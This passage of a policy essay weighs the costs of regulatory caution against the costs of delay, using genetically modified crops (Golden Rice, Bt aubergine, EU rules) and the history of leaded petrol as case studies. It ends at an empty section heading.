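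Suppose a breeder wants rapeseed that tolerates a weedkiller. The breeder could expose seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations, and keep any plant that survives spraying, or could insert a gene from a bacterium. Either plant would encourage farmers to spray and could pass the trait to wild relatives. European law exempts the first plant from the rules on modified organisms and requires a full assessment of the second. Under the American principle, regulators should treat the two alike. The United States has followed that principle only loosely, because for decades the Department of Agriculture's review depended largely on the method, specifically whether the developer had used DNA from a plant pest.

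### The European moratorium

Europe approved several modified crops in the mid-1990s and then stopped in October 1998, although no law required it to. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until there were rules for labelling and tracing modified food, and the Commission did not override them. Trust in official reassurance was low. British ministers had insisted for years that beef from cattle with BSE was safe, then admitted in 1996 that it had probably killed people. Approvals resumed in May 2004, with a sweetcorn for import.

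The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled largely in their favour in 2006. It found that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in processing applications, and that bans in six European countries lacked a proper risk assessment, since the EU's own scientific committees had already reviewed those crops and seen no grounds for a ban. The panel did not object to Europe requiring approval before sale. It also expressly declined to decide whether modified crops were safe, although critics of European policy sometimes cite the ruling as a scientific verdict.

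The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that the worst effects were in Africa. African governments sold food to Europe and took its advice on drafting biosafety laws, and European campaign groups were active in their capitals. His best-known example is Zambia, where President Levy Mwanawasa refused American maize in 2002 because some of it was genetically modified, even though a drought had left well over two million Zambians needing food. Several neighbouring countries accepted such maize once it had been milled, so that farmers could not plant the kernels, but Zambia refused it even in that form.

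Zambia's refusal of the maize is very hard to defend on health grounds. Americans had been eating the same maize for years, and hunger was a certain danger. The worry about trade was more reasonable, because European buyers might have rejected Zambian produce if farmers had planted the kernels. Aid agencies found other grain, and the mass starvation many had feared did not happen. Nobody has a reliable count of deaths caused by the refusal, so claims that it killed thousands are speculation.

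Kenya is a clearer case of a government acting on bad evidence. It banned imports of modified food in November 2012, two months after a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini reported tumours in rats fed modified maize. The team used groups of only ten rats from a strain that often develops tumours anyway, and the journal retracted the paper in 2013. Kenya kept the ban until 2022.

Europe's influence had limits. South Africa has grown modified maize for food since around 2000, and India and China grow large areas of Bt cotton. Asian and African governments have mostly hesitated over crops that people eat directly. Their hesitation could reflect European pressure, but also unease among their own voters.

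### What the crops have done on farms

In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies of modified soy, maize and cotton. On average, modified crops raised yields by 22%, cut pesticide use by 37% and increased farmers' profits by 68%. Insect-resistant crops did better than herbicide-tolerant ones, and farmers in developing countries gained more than those in rich ones.

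The difference between countries makes sense because a Bt gene raises yields only by saving the part of the harvest that insects would have eaten. A farmer who can't afford good insecticides and loses 30% of the crop keeps 7 tonnes out of a possible 10. If a Bt variety cuts the loss to 5%, the harvest rises to 9.5 tonnes, a gain of 36%. A farmer who already sprays effectively and loses only 5% has almost nothing to gain in yield, though spraying less saves money.

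Many of the 147 studies were farm surveys, and skilled farmers tend to try new seed first, so some of the measured gain may be due to their skill. Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender (2023) reduced this problem by using national statistics. They compared crops that have a modified version with crops that don't, in countries that allowed modified seed and countries that didn't, before and after the seed became available. They too found higher yields, especially in poor countries. They calculate that the world would have needed 3.4% more cropland to produce its 2019 harvest without modified crops. They also estimate that bans have limited the worldwide gain to a third of what it could have been, assuming that countries with bans would have gained as much as similar countries without bans.

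The gains for Europe would be smaller. Julian Park and colleagues estimated in 2011 that restrictions cost European farmers between €443 million and €929 million a year, less than 1% of their sales. Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim (2022) calculated that growing modified crops in Europe could avoid greenhouse gases equal to 7.5% of the EU's farm emissions. Most of the reduction would come from clearing less land elsewhere, since Europe would import less food.

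The broadest safety review is a 2016 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Its committee examined more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that food from modified crops was less safe than other food. The committee reviewed animal feeding trials and compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten such food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they mostly hadn't. It found no difference that modified food could explain in rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, autism, coeliac disease or food allergies. Comparing whole countries would miss a small effect but should have revealed a large one by now.

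The same committee was less positive about yields than the industry is, finding no sign that American yields rose faster after farmers adopted modified crops than before. This fits the arithmetic above, since American farmers already controlled insects well.

The environmental record is mixed. Edward Perry and colleagues (2016) followed pesticide purchases by thousands of American farmers from 1998 to 2011. Farmers who grew insect-resistant maize used about 11% less insecticide than those who did not, while those who grew glyphosate-tolerant soy used 28% more herbicide. The gap in herbicide use widened as weeds evolved resistance to glyphosate. More than 50 weed species worldwide are now resistant, and farmers have responded by adding older, often more toxic herbicides.

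Insects have adapted too. Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues (2023) reviewed 73 cases in which researchers had monitored a pest's response to a Bt protein, and in 26 of them resistance had made the crop less effective in the field. Keshav Kranthi and Glenn Davis Stone reported in 2020 that Indian cotton farmers were spending more on insecticide than before Bt cotton arrived, partly because the pink bollworm had become resistant. They also attributed much of the earlier rise in cotton yields to fertiliser and irrigation, though some economists dispute this.

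European restrictions look like an overreaction to the risks of eating modified food. Regulators had real harms from farming to worry about, but those harms come from relying too heavily on one weedkiller or one toxin, and a ban on modified seed is a clumsy way to prevent that. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed only a few, which did not include modified crops. Nassim Taleb objects that the crops carry a tiny risk of ecological ruin on a global scale, and his objection would stand even if every past harvest had been harmless.

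### Golden Rice

The largest death toll blamed on caution over genetically modified crops concerns Golden Rice. Two added genes, one from maize and one from a bacterium, make its grain produce beta-carotene, which the body converts to vitamin A. Children who live mainly on white rice often get too little vitamin A. The deficiency weakens their defences against measles and diarrhoea and can blind them. The World Health Organization has estimated that 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind from it each year and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Gretchen Stevens and colleagues attributed about 105,000 child deaths in 2013 to the deficiency.

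In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over the previous decade because approval of Golden Rice was delayed. They relied on earlier work on how much disease vitamin A deficiency causes in India and how much of it the rice would prevent as farmers gradually adopted it. In one such study, Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Qaim estimated that India lost about 2.3 million healthy life-years a year to the deficiency. The loss Wesseler and Zilberman attributed to delay averages 140,000 a year, about 6% of that total, so they did not assume that Golden Rice would have solved the problem.

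Wesseler and Zilberman then worked out how costly the Indian government must have thought approval would be. Approval is hard to reverse, so a government that expects to learn more has a reason to wait until the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. Suppose the benefits must be at least twice the costs, and a crop would bring $100 million of benefits a year. If the government still holds back, it must put the annual cost at more than $50 million. They used a more elaborate version of this reasoning to conclude that the perceived cost of Golden Rice was at least $199 million a year. They took this as a measure of the opposition's political power, because they saw no real harm that could account for it.

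The inference only works if the Indian government had been asked to approve the crop and chose to wait, but no developer asked India for permission to sell Golden Rice at any point in the decade that Wesseler and Zilberman studied. The first version, which Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer described in 2000, made so little beta-carotene that a child would have had to eat an implausible amount of rice. In 2005, researchers at the seed company Syngenta produced a version with up to 23 times as much, but in an American variety that Asian farmers don't grow.

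Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, who studies agricultural technology, have made this objection most fully. In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter accusing Greenpeace of blocking the rice. Stone and Glover replied that activists were not the main obstacle, because the rice was not ready. Protesters tore up a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, but it was one of several, and the trials still produced results, which were disappointing.

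The problem was the location of the new genes in the plant's DNA. The location differs each time scientists insert genes, and regulators approve each insertion, called an event, separately. The developers had chosen an event called GR2R, but in field trials in 2012 and 2013, plants carrying it yielded less than the ordinary varieties. Indian researchers later found that the insertion had disrupted a gene involved in growth, leaving plants pale and stunted. The breeders had to start again with another event, GR2E, and cross it into local varieties over several generations.

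Potrykus and Adrian Dubock, who managed the project, reply that regulation also caused the breeding trouble. A conventional breeder plants thousands of candidates outdoors and throws away the bad ones. Under the rules for modified crops, every outdoor trial needed a permit, and a full set of safety tests on one candidate could cost millions of dollars, so the team had to choose early, with little field testing. With freer testing, they would probably have noticed GR2R's defects years sooner.

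Their reply has force for the years when the team was choosing an event, but it cannot account for the weak first version or for the time that crossing takes. The delay divides roughly like this:

| Years | Stage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | Raising the amount of beta-carotene | Science |
| 2005–2013 | Choosing and testing GR2R | Faulty insertion, made worse by limits on field trials |
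| 2013–2017 | Breeding GR2E into Asian varieties | Breeding |
| 2017–2021 | Official review in the Philippines | Mostly regulation |
| Since 2024 | Ban on planting | Court order |

Regulation therefore probably caused well under half of the delay before 2021, and Wesseler and Zilberman's figure is too high as an estimate of what regulators cost India in the 2000s. The delay since then is much easier to blame on caution.

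### Approval and ban in the Philippines

Philippine rules on modified crops were unstable even before Golden Rice reached the regulators. In December 2015 the Supreme Court stopped trials of an insect-resistant aubergine and struck down the existing regulations, so the government had to write new ones (USDA, *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual*, 2016). The court reversed itself the following July, reasoning that the trials were already over. Under the present rules, a standard evaluation is supposed to take 35 to 40 working days. The Golden Rice developers applied for food approval in early 2017 and received it in December 2019. During this wait, Corpuz (2018) noted in *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual* that biosafety applications were taking a long time.

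Regulators did not cause all of the delay after that. The field tests were complete by October 2019, but a year later Bedford (2020), in *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual*, still expected the application to grow the rice commercially, after the pandemic had delayed much of the country's work on biotechnology. In July 2021 the government became the first in the world to grant permission. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already accepted the rice as safe to eat, according to *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* by ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology. Farmers in selected provinces were planting Golden Rice by late 2022.

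In October 2022 Greenpeace and Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, asked the Supreme Court to stop Golden Rice and the aubergine. They sought a writ of kalikasan, a remedy for violations of the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The case went to the Court of Appeals, which ruled for them on 17 April 2024, according to the Inquirer, a Manila newspaper. The court revoked the permits for both crops and ordered their developers to stop commercial planting, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects. In August it narrowed the decision to those two crops.

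The wording resembles the Rio Declaration, which states a weak form of precaution, but the judges went further. They treated incomplete evidence of safety as enough to stop a crop that four sets of food regulators had cleared. They were applying an existing rule of Philippine court procedure, which directs judges to resolve such doubts in favour of the environment. That rule is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle.

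PhilRice, the state institute that developed the local varieties, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision. The court was still considering the case in December 2025 and the ban remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Government projects to distribute the rice had stopped. Bangladesh had not approved the crop seven years after developers applied in 2017.

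The Philippines still allows other modified crops, and its farmers grow 741,000 hectares of modified maize. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that in April 2026 regulators approved a different modified rice for planting, with extra iron and zinc to reduce anaemia and stunting. Masipag objected again, complaining of weak safeguards and threats to traditional varieties and farmers' livelihoods, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026). The complaint about livelihoods is partly a dispute over who controls seed, which no safety test could settle.

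The number of lives lost to the ban depends on how well the rice works when families cook it at home, which nobody has measured. In one trial, Chinese children converted its beta-carotene to vitamin A efficiently. The journal retracted the study in 2015 because the researchers could not document proper parental consent, not because the measurements were wrong. But beta-carotene breaks down while rice is in storage. Other measures work. Vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without Golden Rice, while the government was handing out vitamin capsules and fortifying food. The rice would be most useful to the many children whom those programmes still miss.

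### One aubergine, two governments

Aubergine offers a cleaner comparison, because neighbouring India and Bangladesh considered nearly the same crop and decided differently. A caterpillar called the fruit and shoot borer tunnels into the fruit, where sprays hardly reach it, and some South Asian farmers spray dozens of times a season. The Indian seed company Mahyco developed a Bt aubergine that kills the borer and shared the technology with public institutes in Bangladesh and the Philippines.

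India's regulatory committee cleared the crop in October 2009. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held public meetings in seven cities, and in February 2010 he imposed a moratorium that is still in place. He called the decision precautionary and cited disagreement among scientists, opposition from state governments, a lack of independent testing and public distrust. He did not report any finding that the aubergine had harmed anyone. *Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2024) is misleading when it attributes the moratorium to serious health concerns that emerged in field trials.

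Bangladesh approved four varieties of Bt eggplant, which is genetically modified to resist an insect pest, in October 2013, and 20 farmers planted them the next year. By 2018 more than 27,000 were growing them. Akhter Ahmed, John Hoddinott and colleagues ran a randomised trial in the 2017–18 season with about 1,200 farmers in 200 villages. Farmers in half the villages received Bt seed, and those in the other half received the same variety without the Bt gene. Bt farmers harvested 51% more per hectare, and their net revenue rose by 128%. Because the seed was assigned at random, farmers' skill cannot explain the difference. Bt farmers also sprayed less, and among those with existing health problems consistent with pesticide poisoning, fewer reported symptoms.

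This is better evidence of a loss from caution than any for Golden Rice, because researchers measured the benefit on real farms. But it covers only one season, and borers could become resistant, as pink bollworms did. The American aid agency that had promoted the crop also paid for the trial, although random assignment leaves little room for a funder to influence the result. Indian farmers grow far more aubergine than Bangladeshi farmers and face the same pest. Unless the Bangladeshi results were a fluke, India's moratorium has cost its farmers a great deal of money and exposed them to insecticide for no demonstrated gain in safety.

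### Europe's new law on gene editing

Since about 2012, scientists have been able to alter a plant's own genes at a chosen point, often leaving no foreign DNA behind. In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way came under the EU's 2001 law on genetically modified organisms. A plant with one deliberate mutation therefore needed a full assessment, even though a plant with thousands of random mutations from radiation did not.

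The EU has now changed the law. According to the European Commission, the new rules passed on 17 June 2026 and came into force on 16 July, but they will not apply until 17 July 2028. They cover targeted mutation and the insertion of genes from plants that breeders could already cross with the crop. Category 1 plants have only changes that could have occurred in nature or through conventional breeding, within limits on the number and size of the changes. Once an authority has verified this, the plants are exempt from the law on genetically modified organisms. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, though regulators can ask for less data when the risk looks low.

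The Council of the European Union's *Draft Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026) sets out the compromises behind the text. Parliament wanted category 1 products labelled through to retail sale, but the Council accepted labels only on seed. Parliament did get herbicide-tolerant plants excluded from category 1. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category, and governments may still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants.

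Supporters of the crops tend to read the law as an admission that Europe had been wrong, and for gene editing they are largely right. The preamble to the EU's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) cites a 2021 Commission study that found the old requirements could be "disproportionate or inadequate" for such plants, given the evidence of their safety. EFSA had found no specific hazards linked to the techniques. The lawmakers of 2001 could not have foreseen these methods, so applying the old law to them was a failure to update the rules more than a misjudgement of risk. The correction will still have taken ten years from the court's ruling.

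The law leaves the existing rules for transgenic crops unchanged, so Golden Rice, which contains maize and bacterial genes, would stay under them. Lawmakers stated in the preamble that there was no indication that these rules needed to change, and that foreign genes might carry specific risks. They also excluded from category 1 any plant edited to tolerate herbicides or produce an insecticide, the two traits behind nearly every modified crop in the world.

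According to the preamble, herbicide-tolerant plants are excluded because they can encourage resistant weeds and heavier spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". If spraying is the danger, the rule should also cover the conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant sunflowers that European farmers already grow, which need no authorisation as modified organisms.

The reform also had a practical motive unrelated to past mistakes. Laboratories often cannot tell an edited plant from one that acquired the same mutation by chance, so inspectors could not have enforced the old law. Six governments still voted against the reform in April 2026, and Austria argued that dropping risk assessment for category 1 plants violates the precautionary principle, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*.

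### Shoppers and supermarkets

Companies themselves withdrew much of the modified food from sale in Europe, although critics often attribute its absence entirely to regulators. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well. The public mood changed after a scientist, Árpád Pusztai, said on television in 1998 that modified potatoes had harmed rats. By the end of 1999 the big chains had removed the purée and were taking modified ingredients out of their own brands, though no government had ordered them to.

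Buyers' resistance also stopped two genetically modified crops in the United States, where approval was not the obstacle. American regulators cleared Monsanto's insect-resistant potato in 1995, but McDonald's and the large potato processors didn't want it, and Monsanto stopped selling it in 2001. In 2004 the company gave up on a herbicide-tolerant wheat, largely because North American growers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan.

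Regulation and consumer refusal are hard to separate completely, since a moratorium suggests to shoppers that something is wrong. The best evidence suggests that labels instead reduce opposition. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) found that opposition to modified food fell by 19% in Vermont, relative to other states, after a labelling law took effect there. Europeans also consume modified crops indirectly. The EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, mostly modified, to feed animals, and the resulting meat and milk need no label.

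It is unclear whether Filipino parents would buy Golden Rice, which is yellow. In a survey of 333 adults described in ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026), the best predictors of willingness to eat the rice were reliable information and confidence that shops would stock it. But people's stated intentions are a poor guide to what they will buy, especially if the new rice costs more or looks strange.

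European regulators are therefore responsible mainly for the loss in animal feed, such as modified maize that farmers could have grown for livestock whose meat would not have needed a label. Supermarkets would probably have kept most modified food off the shelves whatever the rules were. In India and the Philippines, scientific regulators had approved the crops, but a minister in India and a court in the Philippines stopped them before most shoppers could refuse them.

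## The case that delay costs more: leaded petrol

People who think delay is the worse error usually begin with leaded petrol, because governments did not start removing the lead until half a century after the warnings of 1925. Hardly anyone now disputes that the fuel did great harm, unlike nuclear power or genetically modified crops. People still disagree about how large the harm was, how much of it anyone could have foreseen, and whether stricter officials could have prevented it when the industry was paying for nearly all the research.

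### Why refiners chose lead

A petrol engine gets more power from its fuel if the piston compresses the fuel and air more before the spark lights them. Too much compression makes part of the mixture explode before the flame reaches it. Engineers call this knock, and it wastes power and can wreck the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon of petrol prevented knock. The lead left the exhaust as fine dust.

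General Motors already knew of other remedies for knock. According to Kovarik's history of the additive, *ETHYL* (2005), the company had studied ethanol since 1916, and petrol containing 10–20% ethanol resisted knock as well as leaded petrol did. Blends with benzene also worked, and Standard Oil was selling one around Baltimore and Washington. But a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon, and General Motors expected to make more money from it. Midgley calculated in 1923 that leaded petrol could take 20% of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or $36 million a year. The next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, under a name that avoided the word "lead".

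### The deaths of 1924 and the inquiry

In October 1924, workers making the lead additive for petrol at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Five died within about a week, and some 35 others had severe symptoms. At least six workers had already died at General Motors and DuPont plants. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol. The companies blamed careless workers and insisted the public was safe because the petrol drivers bought contained the additive only in heavily diluted form.

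The US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, said that officials might control conditions in a factory but not across a whole country. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Cumming had planned to spend several days on alternatives to lead, but the meeting ended after less than seven hours.

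Robert Kehoe, an industry toxicologist, set out the position that companies would defend for the next 40 years. Ethyl would stop selling the additive if someone showed an actual danger to the public, but it would not give up so useful a product because of opinions. Under this Kehoe rule, a product stays on sale until its critics prove harm, whereas the Wingspread statement puts the burden of proof on the product's proponents.

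Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. In seven months the committee examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. Some had slightly damaged red blood cells, but none showed obvious signs of poisoning from the fuel. To estimate how much lead people would breathe in the street, one member relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider use and longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to keep investigating, but the Public Health Service never did.

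### Kehoe, Patterson and Needleman

Kehoe was Ethyl's medical director and ran a laboratory in Cincinnati with money from Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors. He compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. Critics objected that everyone in the plant was breathing the fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too, but their food and utensils also contained lead, so he still had no uncontaminated group to compare with his workers. His studies led doctors to treat lead as harmless below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) in adults and 60 in children.

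Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had dated the Earth by measuring lead in rocks, discovered Kehoe's mistake almost by accident. He had to keep lead out of his samples to measure them accurately, and he found it everywhere, even in his own hair. In 1965 he published calculations that people carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead, and he suggested that it was harming them. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Patterson then lost his research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Polar ice later confirmed his main finding, as layers from recent decades held far more lead than pre-industrial layers.

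Patterson had shown that the lead was unnatural, but not that such amounts were harmful, though there were good reasons to suspect they were. Lead resembles calcium, which nerve cells use to send signals, so it interferes with a child's brain while connections are forming, and the damage is mostly permanent. In adults, lead raises blood pressure and harms the kidneys and blood vessels, which causes heart attacks and strokes.

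Herbert Needleman, who later co-wrote the history with Gee, looked for harm from lead in children who had never seemed ill. Blood tests reveal mainly recent exposure, so he used milk teeth, which accumulate lead for years. He and his colleagues collected teeth from more than 2,000 young schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. In 1979 they reported that the 58 children with the most lead scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test than the 100 with the least, after allowing for differences such as the mother's intelligence. Teachers who did not know the children's lead levels also rated those with more lead as more distractible.

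A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman in the early 1980s of manipulating his data, and advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected the charge. In 1991 he faced a misconduct inquiry that, on Kovarik's account, a law firm representing Ethyl had suggested. Investigators found errors in the 1979 paper but no misconduct. The result no longer depends on his work. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined seven studies that had followed children from infancy, and their results fit a simple curve:

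IQ points lost ≈ 2.7 × ln(higher blood lead ÷ lower blood lead)

Raising a child's blood lead from 1 to 10 µg/dL lowers IQ by about 6 points, while raising it from 10 to 20 lowers it by only about 2 more. Most of the damage therefore happens at levels that Kehoe considered natural. The average American child had 13.7 µg/dL in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000, which on this curve is a difference of about 5 points. Few parents would notice 5 points in one child, but lowering a population's average by that much roughly doubles the number of people who score below 70.

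### Smog, lawsuits and blood tests

American carmakers gave up lead mainly because of smog. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required them to cut three exhaust pollutants by 90%, and General Motors planned to do so with catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so new cars needed unleaded petrol from the mid-1970s. Medical officers at the EPA feared that lead would return if someone invented a converter that it didn't damage, so they pressed for a separate limit on lead to protect health.

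In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce lead from about 2.2 grams a gallon to 0.5 by the end of the decade. Ethyl and DuPont sued, and in 1974 a panel of judges threw out the rule as "arbitrary and capricious". The full appeals court restored it in 1976, holding that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm.

Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in petrol fell by about half while a national health survey happened to be taking blood samples across the United States. Joseph Annest and colleagues found from the samples that Americans' average blood lead fell by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 µg/dL. This was very hard to reconcile with Kehoe's view that most lead in the blood was natural. EPA's economists then checked whether diet, the seasons or the order in which the survey visited different places could explain the fall, and compared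 it with separate records from Chicago and New York.

If nothing but petrol had changed, a 37% drop in blood lead from halving petrol lead would mean that petrol supplied about three-quarters of the lead in people's blood. That estimate is probably too high, because food companies were also starting to abandon lead solder in cans. In an experiment in northern Italy, refiners switched to Australian lead with an unusual mix of isotopes, and researchers traced it in local people's blood. It made up about a quarter of the blood lead of adults in Turin. That probably understates petrol's share, because the experiment lasted only a few years and missed lead from earlier petrol in soil and food.

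### The 1985 cost-benefit analysis

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol. EPA instead tightened them modestly in 1982, expecting leaded petrol to disappear as old cars went out of use. But leaded petrol was cheaper, and many drivers put it in cars with catalytic converters. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) cites this fuel switching and tampering with engines as major reasons for acting again. By 1985 about 16% of the cars that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, and the agency's forecast of lead use in 1988 was 67% higher than the forecast it had made three years earlier.

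The agency's economists worked out what a much faster cut would cost and save. In Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, they used a model of the refining industry to estimate the price of making high-octane petrol without lead. Their figures for 1986 were as follows:

| Effect of the cut in 1986 | Value |
|---|---|
| Less car maintenance | $914 million |
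| Children's medical care and special teaching avoided | $600 million |
| Less pollution of other kinds | $222 million |
| Better fuel economy | $187 million |
| Extra refining costs | −$608 million |
| **Net benefit** | **about $1.3 billion** |

The extra refining cost was about half a cent per gallon of petrol sold in the country. The savings on spark plugs, exhaust systems and oil changes alone were larger. The economists did not count the earnings that children lose when lead lowers their IQ. They calculated $5.9 billion in benefits from lower blood pressure among middle-aged men, but the agency did not rely on this estimate because the studies were new.

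EPA (1985) announced on 4 March that refiners would have to cut lead from 1.10 grams per leaded gallon to 0.50 in July and 0.10 the following January. In 1987, EPA reviewed 15 of its economic analyses and found that the one on lead in petrol had produced the largest gain, $6.7 billion, by recommending a stricter rule. Congress's ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in January 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

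The economist A. Myrick Freeman ranks the removal of lead from petrol among the clear successes of American environmental law (Freeman, in *Environmental Policy Since Earth Day I*). Frank Ackerman, Lisa Heinzerling and Rachel Massey object that cost-benefit analysis would not have supported it in 1973, when nobody had the blood data, and that the Environmental Protection Agency got those data only because it had already acted as a precaution. A reply published by the Cato Institute questions whether their reconstruction is fair. Ackerman and his colleagues are right about the health evidence. But if the savings on vehicle maintenance were nearly as large in 1973 as in 1985, a careful analyst might have supported cutting lead without any blood data.

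### How much harm it did

The best-known estimate of how much IQ Americans have lost to lead comes from Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben (2022). They estimated how much lead each generation of Americans alive in 2015 had in their blood as young children. They used national surveys for people born since the mid-1970s, and inferred the levels for older people from the amount of leaded petrol sold when they were small. They then converted these levels into lost IQ and got a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. People born in the late 1960s lost an average of almost 6 points.

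That total covers lead from every source, including paint and food cans. If petrol supplied between a quarter and three-quarters of it, petrol accounts for very roughly 200 million to 600 million points. The figures for people born before the surveys are much less certain than the rest.

Scott Grosse and colleagues (2002) estimated that falling blood lead since 1976 had raised the IQ of young American children by 2.2 to 4.7 points. They assumed that each point raises earnings by 1.76%, so at the low end a child with expected lifetime earnings of $723,000 would gain about $28,000. For the 3.8 million children born each year, the total gain is over $100 billion at the low end and $319 billion at the high end. These figures include the benefit of removing lead from cans and paint, but even a quarter of the low figure far exceeds the cost of cleaner petrol.

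Lead's effect on adult deaths is harder to estimate, because places with a lot of lead also tend to have other pollution and more poverty. Alex Hollingsworth and Ivan Rudik (2021) addressed this problem by studying motor racing, which American law had exempted from the ban on leaded petrol. The NASCAR stock-car series switched to unleaded fuel in 2007 but kept racing at the same tracks. They compared counties with and without races before and after the switch, and found that leaded races had raised children's blood lead and the death rate among the elderly. They estimated the damage at more than $1,100 per gram of lead.

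This is good evidence that leaded fuel killed adults, but the estimated cost of $1,100 a gram cannot apply to the 1970s. If a death is valued at $10 million, that figure implies one death for every 9 kilograms of lead. Americans burned nearly 200,000 tonnes a year at the peak, which at that rate would have killed about 20 million people a year, ten times the number who died from all causes. Either each gram does far more harm when there is little lead around, or the estimate is too high.

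Worldwide estimates are even rougher. P. L. Tsai and Thomas Hatfield calculated in 2011 that removing lead from petrol prevented about 1.2 million early deaths a year and was worth $2.4 trillion annually, largely by extending results from a few countries to the rest. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana (2023) attributed 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and stroke in 2019 to lead, with a range of 2.3 million to 8.3 million. The Global Burden of Disease project had estimated about 900,000, because it counted only deaths caused by lead raising blood pressure. Both figures for 2019 cover lead from all sources, not just petrol. By then nearly every country had stopped selling leaded petrol, and people were taking in lead from battery recycling, paint, cookware and spices, although many older people still had lead from petrol in their bones.

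### What officials could have known in 1925

Officials had good reason to be suspicious. Doctors knew that lead builds up in the body, and in 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would hang over busy streets. When Cumming asked General Motors about this, Midgley replied that the company had done no experiments but was confident that the average street would have no detectable lead.

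However, nobody in 1925 could have shown the harm that turned out to matter most, a loss of 5 IQ points in children who seemed well. Hamilton and Henderson feared lead poisoning as doctors then recognised it, with symptoms such as colic and paralysis. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, argued that 27 months of sales would have produced some poisonings if the fuel were dangerous. His argument was weak because lead accumulates slowly, but several health experts at the conference found it persuasive.

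The cost of doing without lead was uncertain too. Ford told one member of the medical committee that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make, while Midgley had put alcohol from farm waste at $2. The alcohol in a gallon of 10% blend would therefore have cost between 1 and 20 cents, when a gallon of petrol sold for around 20. Supply was also a problem. Midgley's profit forecast implies a market of about 6 billion gallons a year, so the blend would have needed 600 million gallons of alcohol, far more than American distilleries were making during Prohibition. Benzene, another alternative to lead, was easier to obtain but causes leukaemia.

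Refiners could have combined several remedies, including better refining, and carmakers could have accepted somewhat weaker engines for a few years. If this had cost 2 cents a gallon, the total would have been $120 million a year, or about $1 per American. That would have been a reasonable price for avoiding a substantial chance of poisoning the whole country. Approving leaded petrol in 1926 was a bad bet, though not an absurd one given what the committee had measured.

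Abandoning the research was much worse. Most of the lead was emitted later. Emissions from European roads rose from 31,000 tonnes in 1955 to 119,000 in 1975. If independent scientists had done Patterson's and Needleman's work even 20 years earlier, governments could have prevented most of the damage without anyone having to foresee it in 1925.

### Timid officials or captive science?

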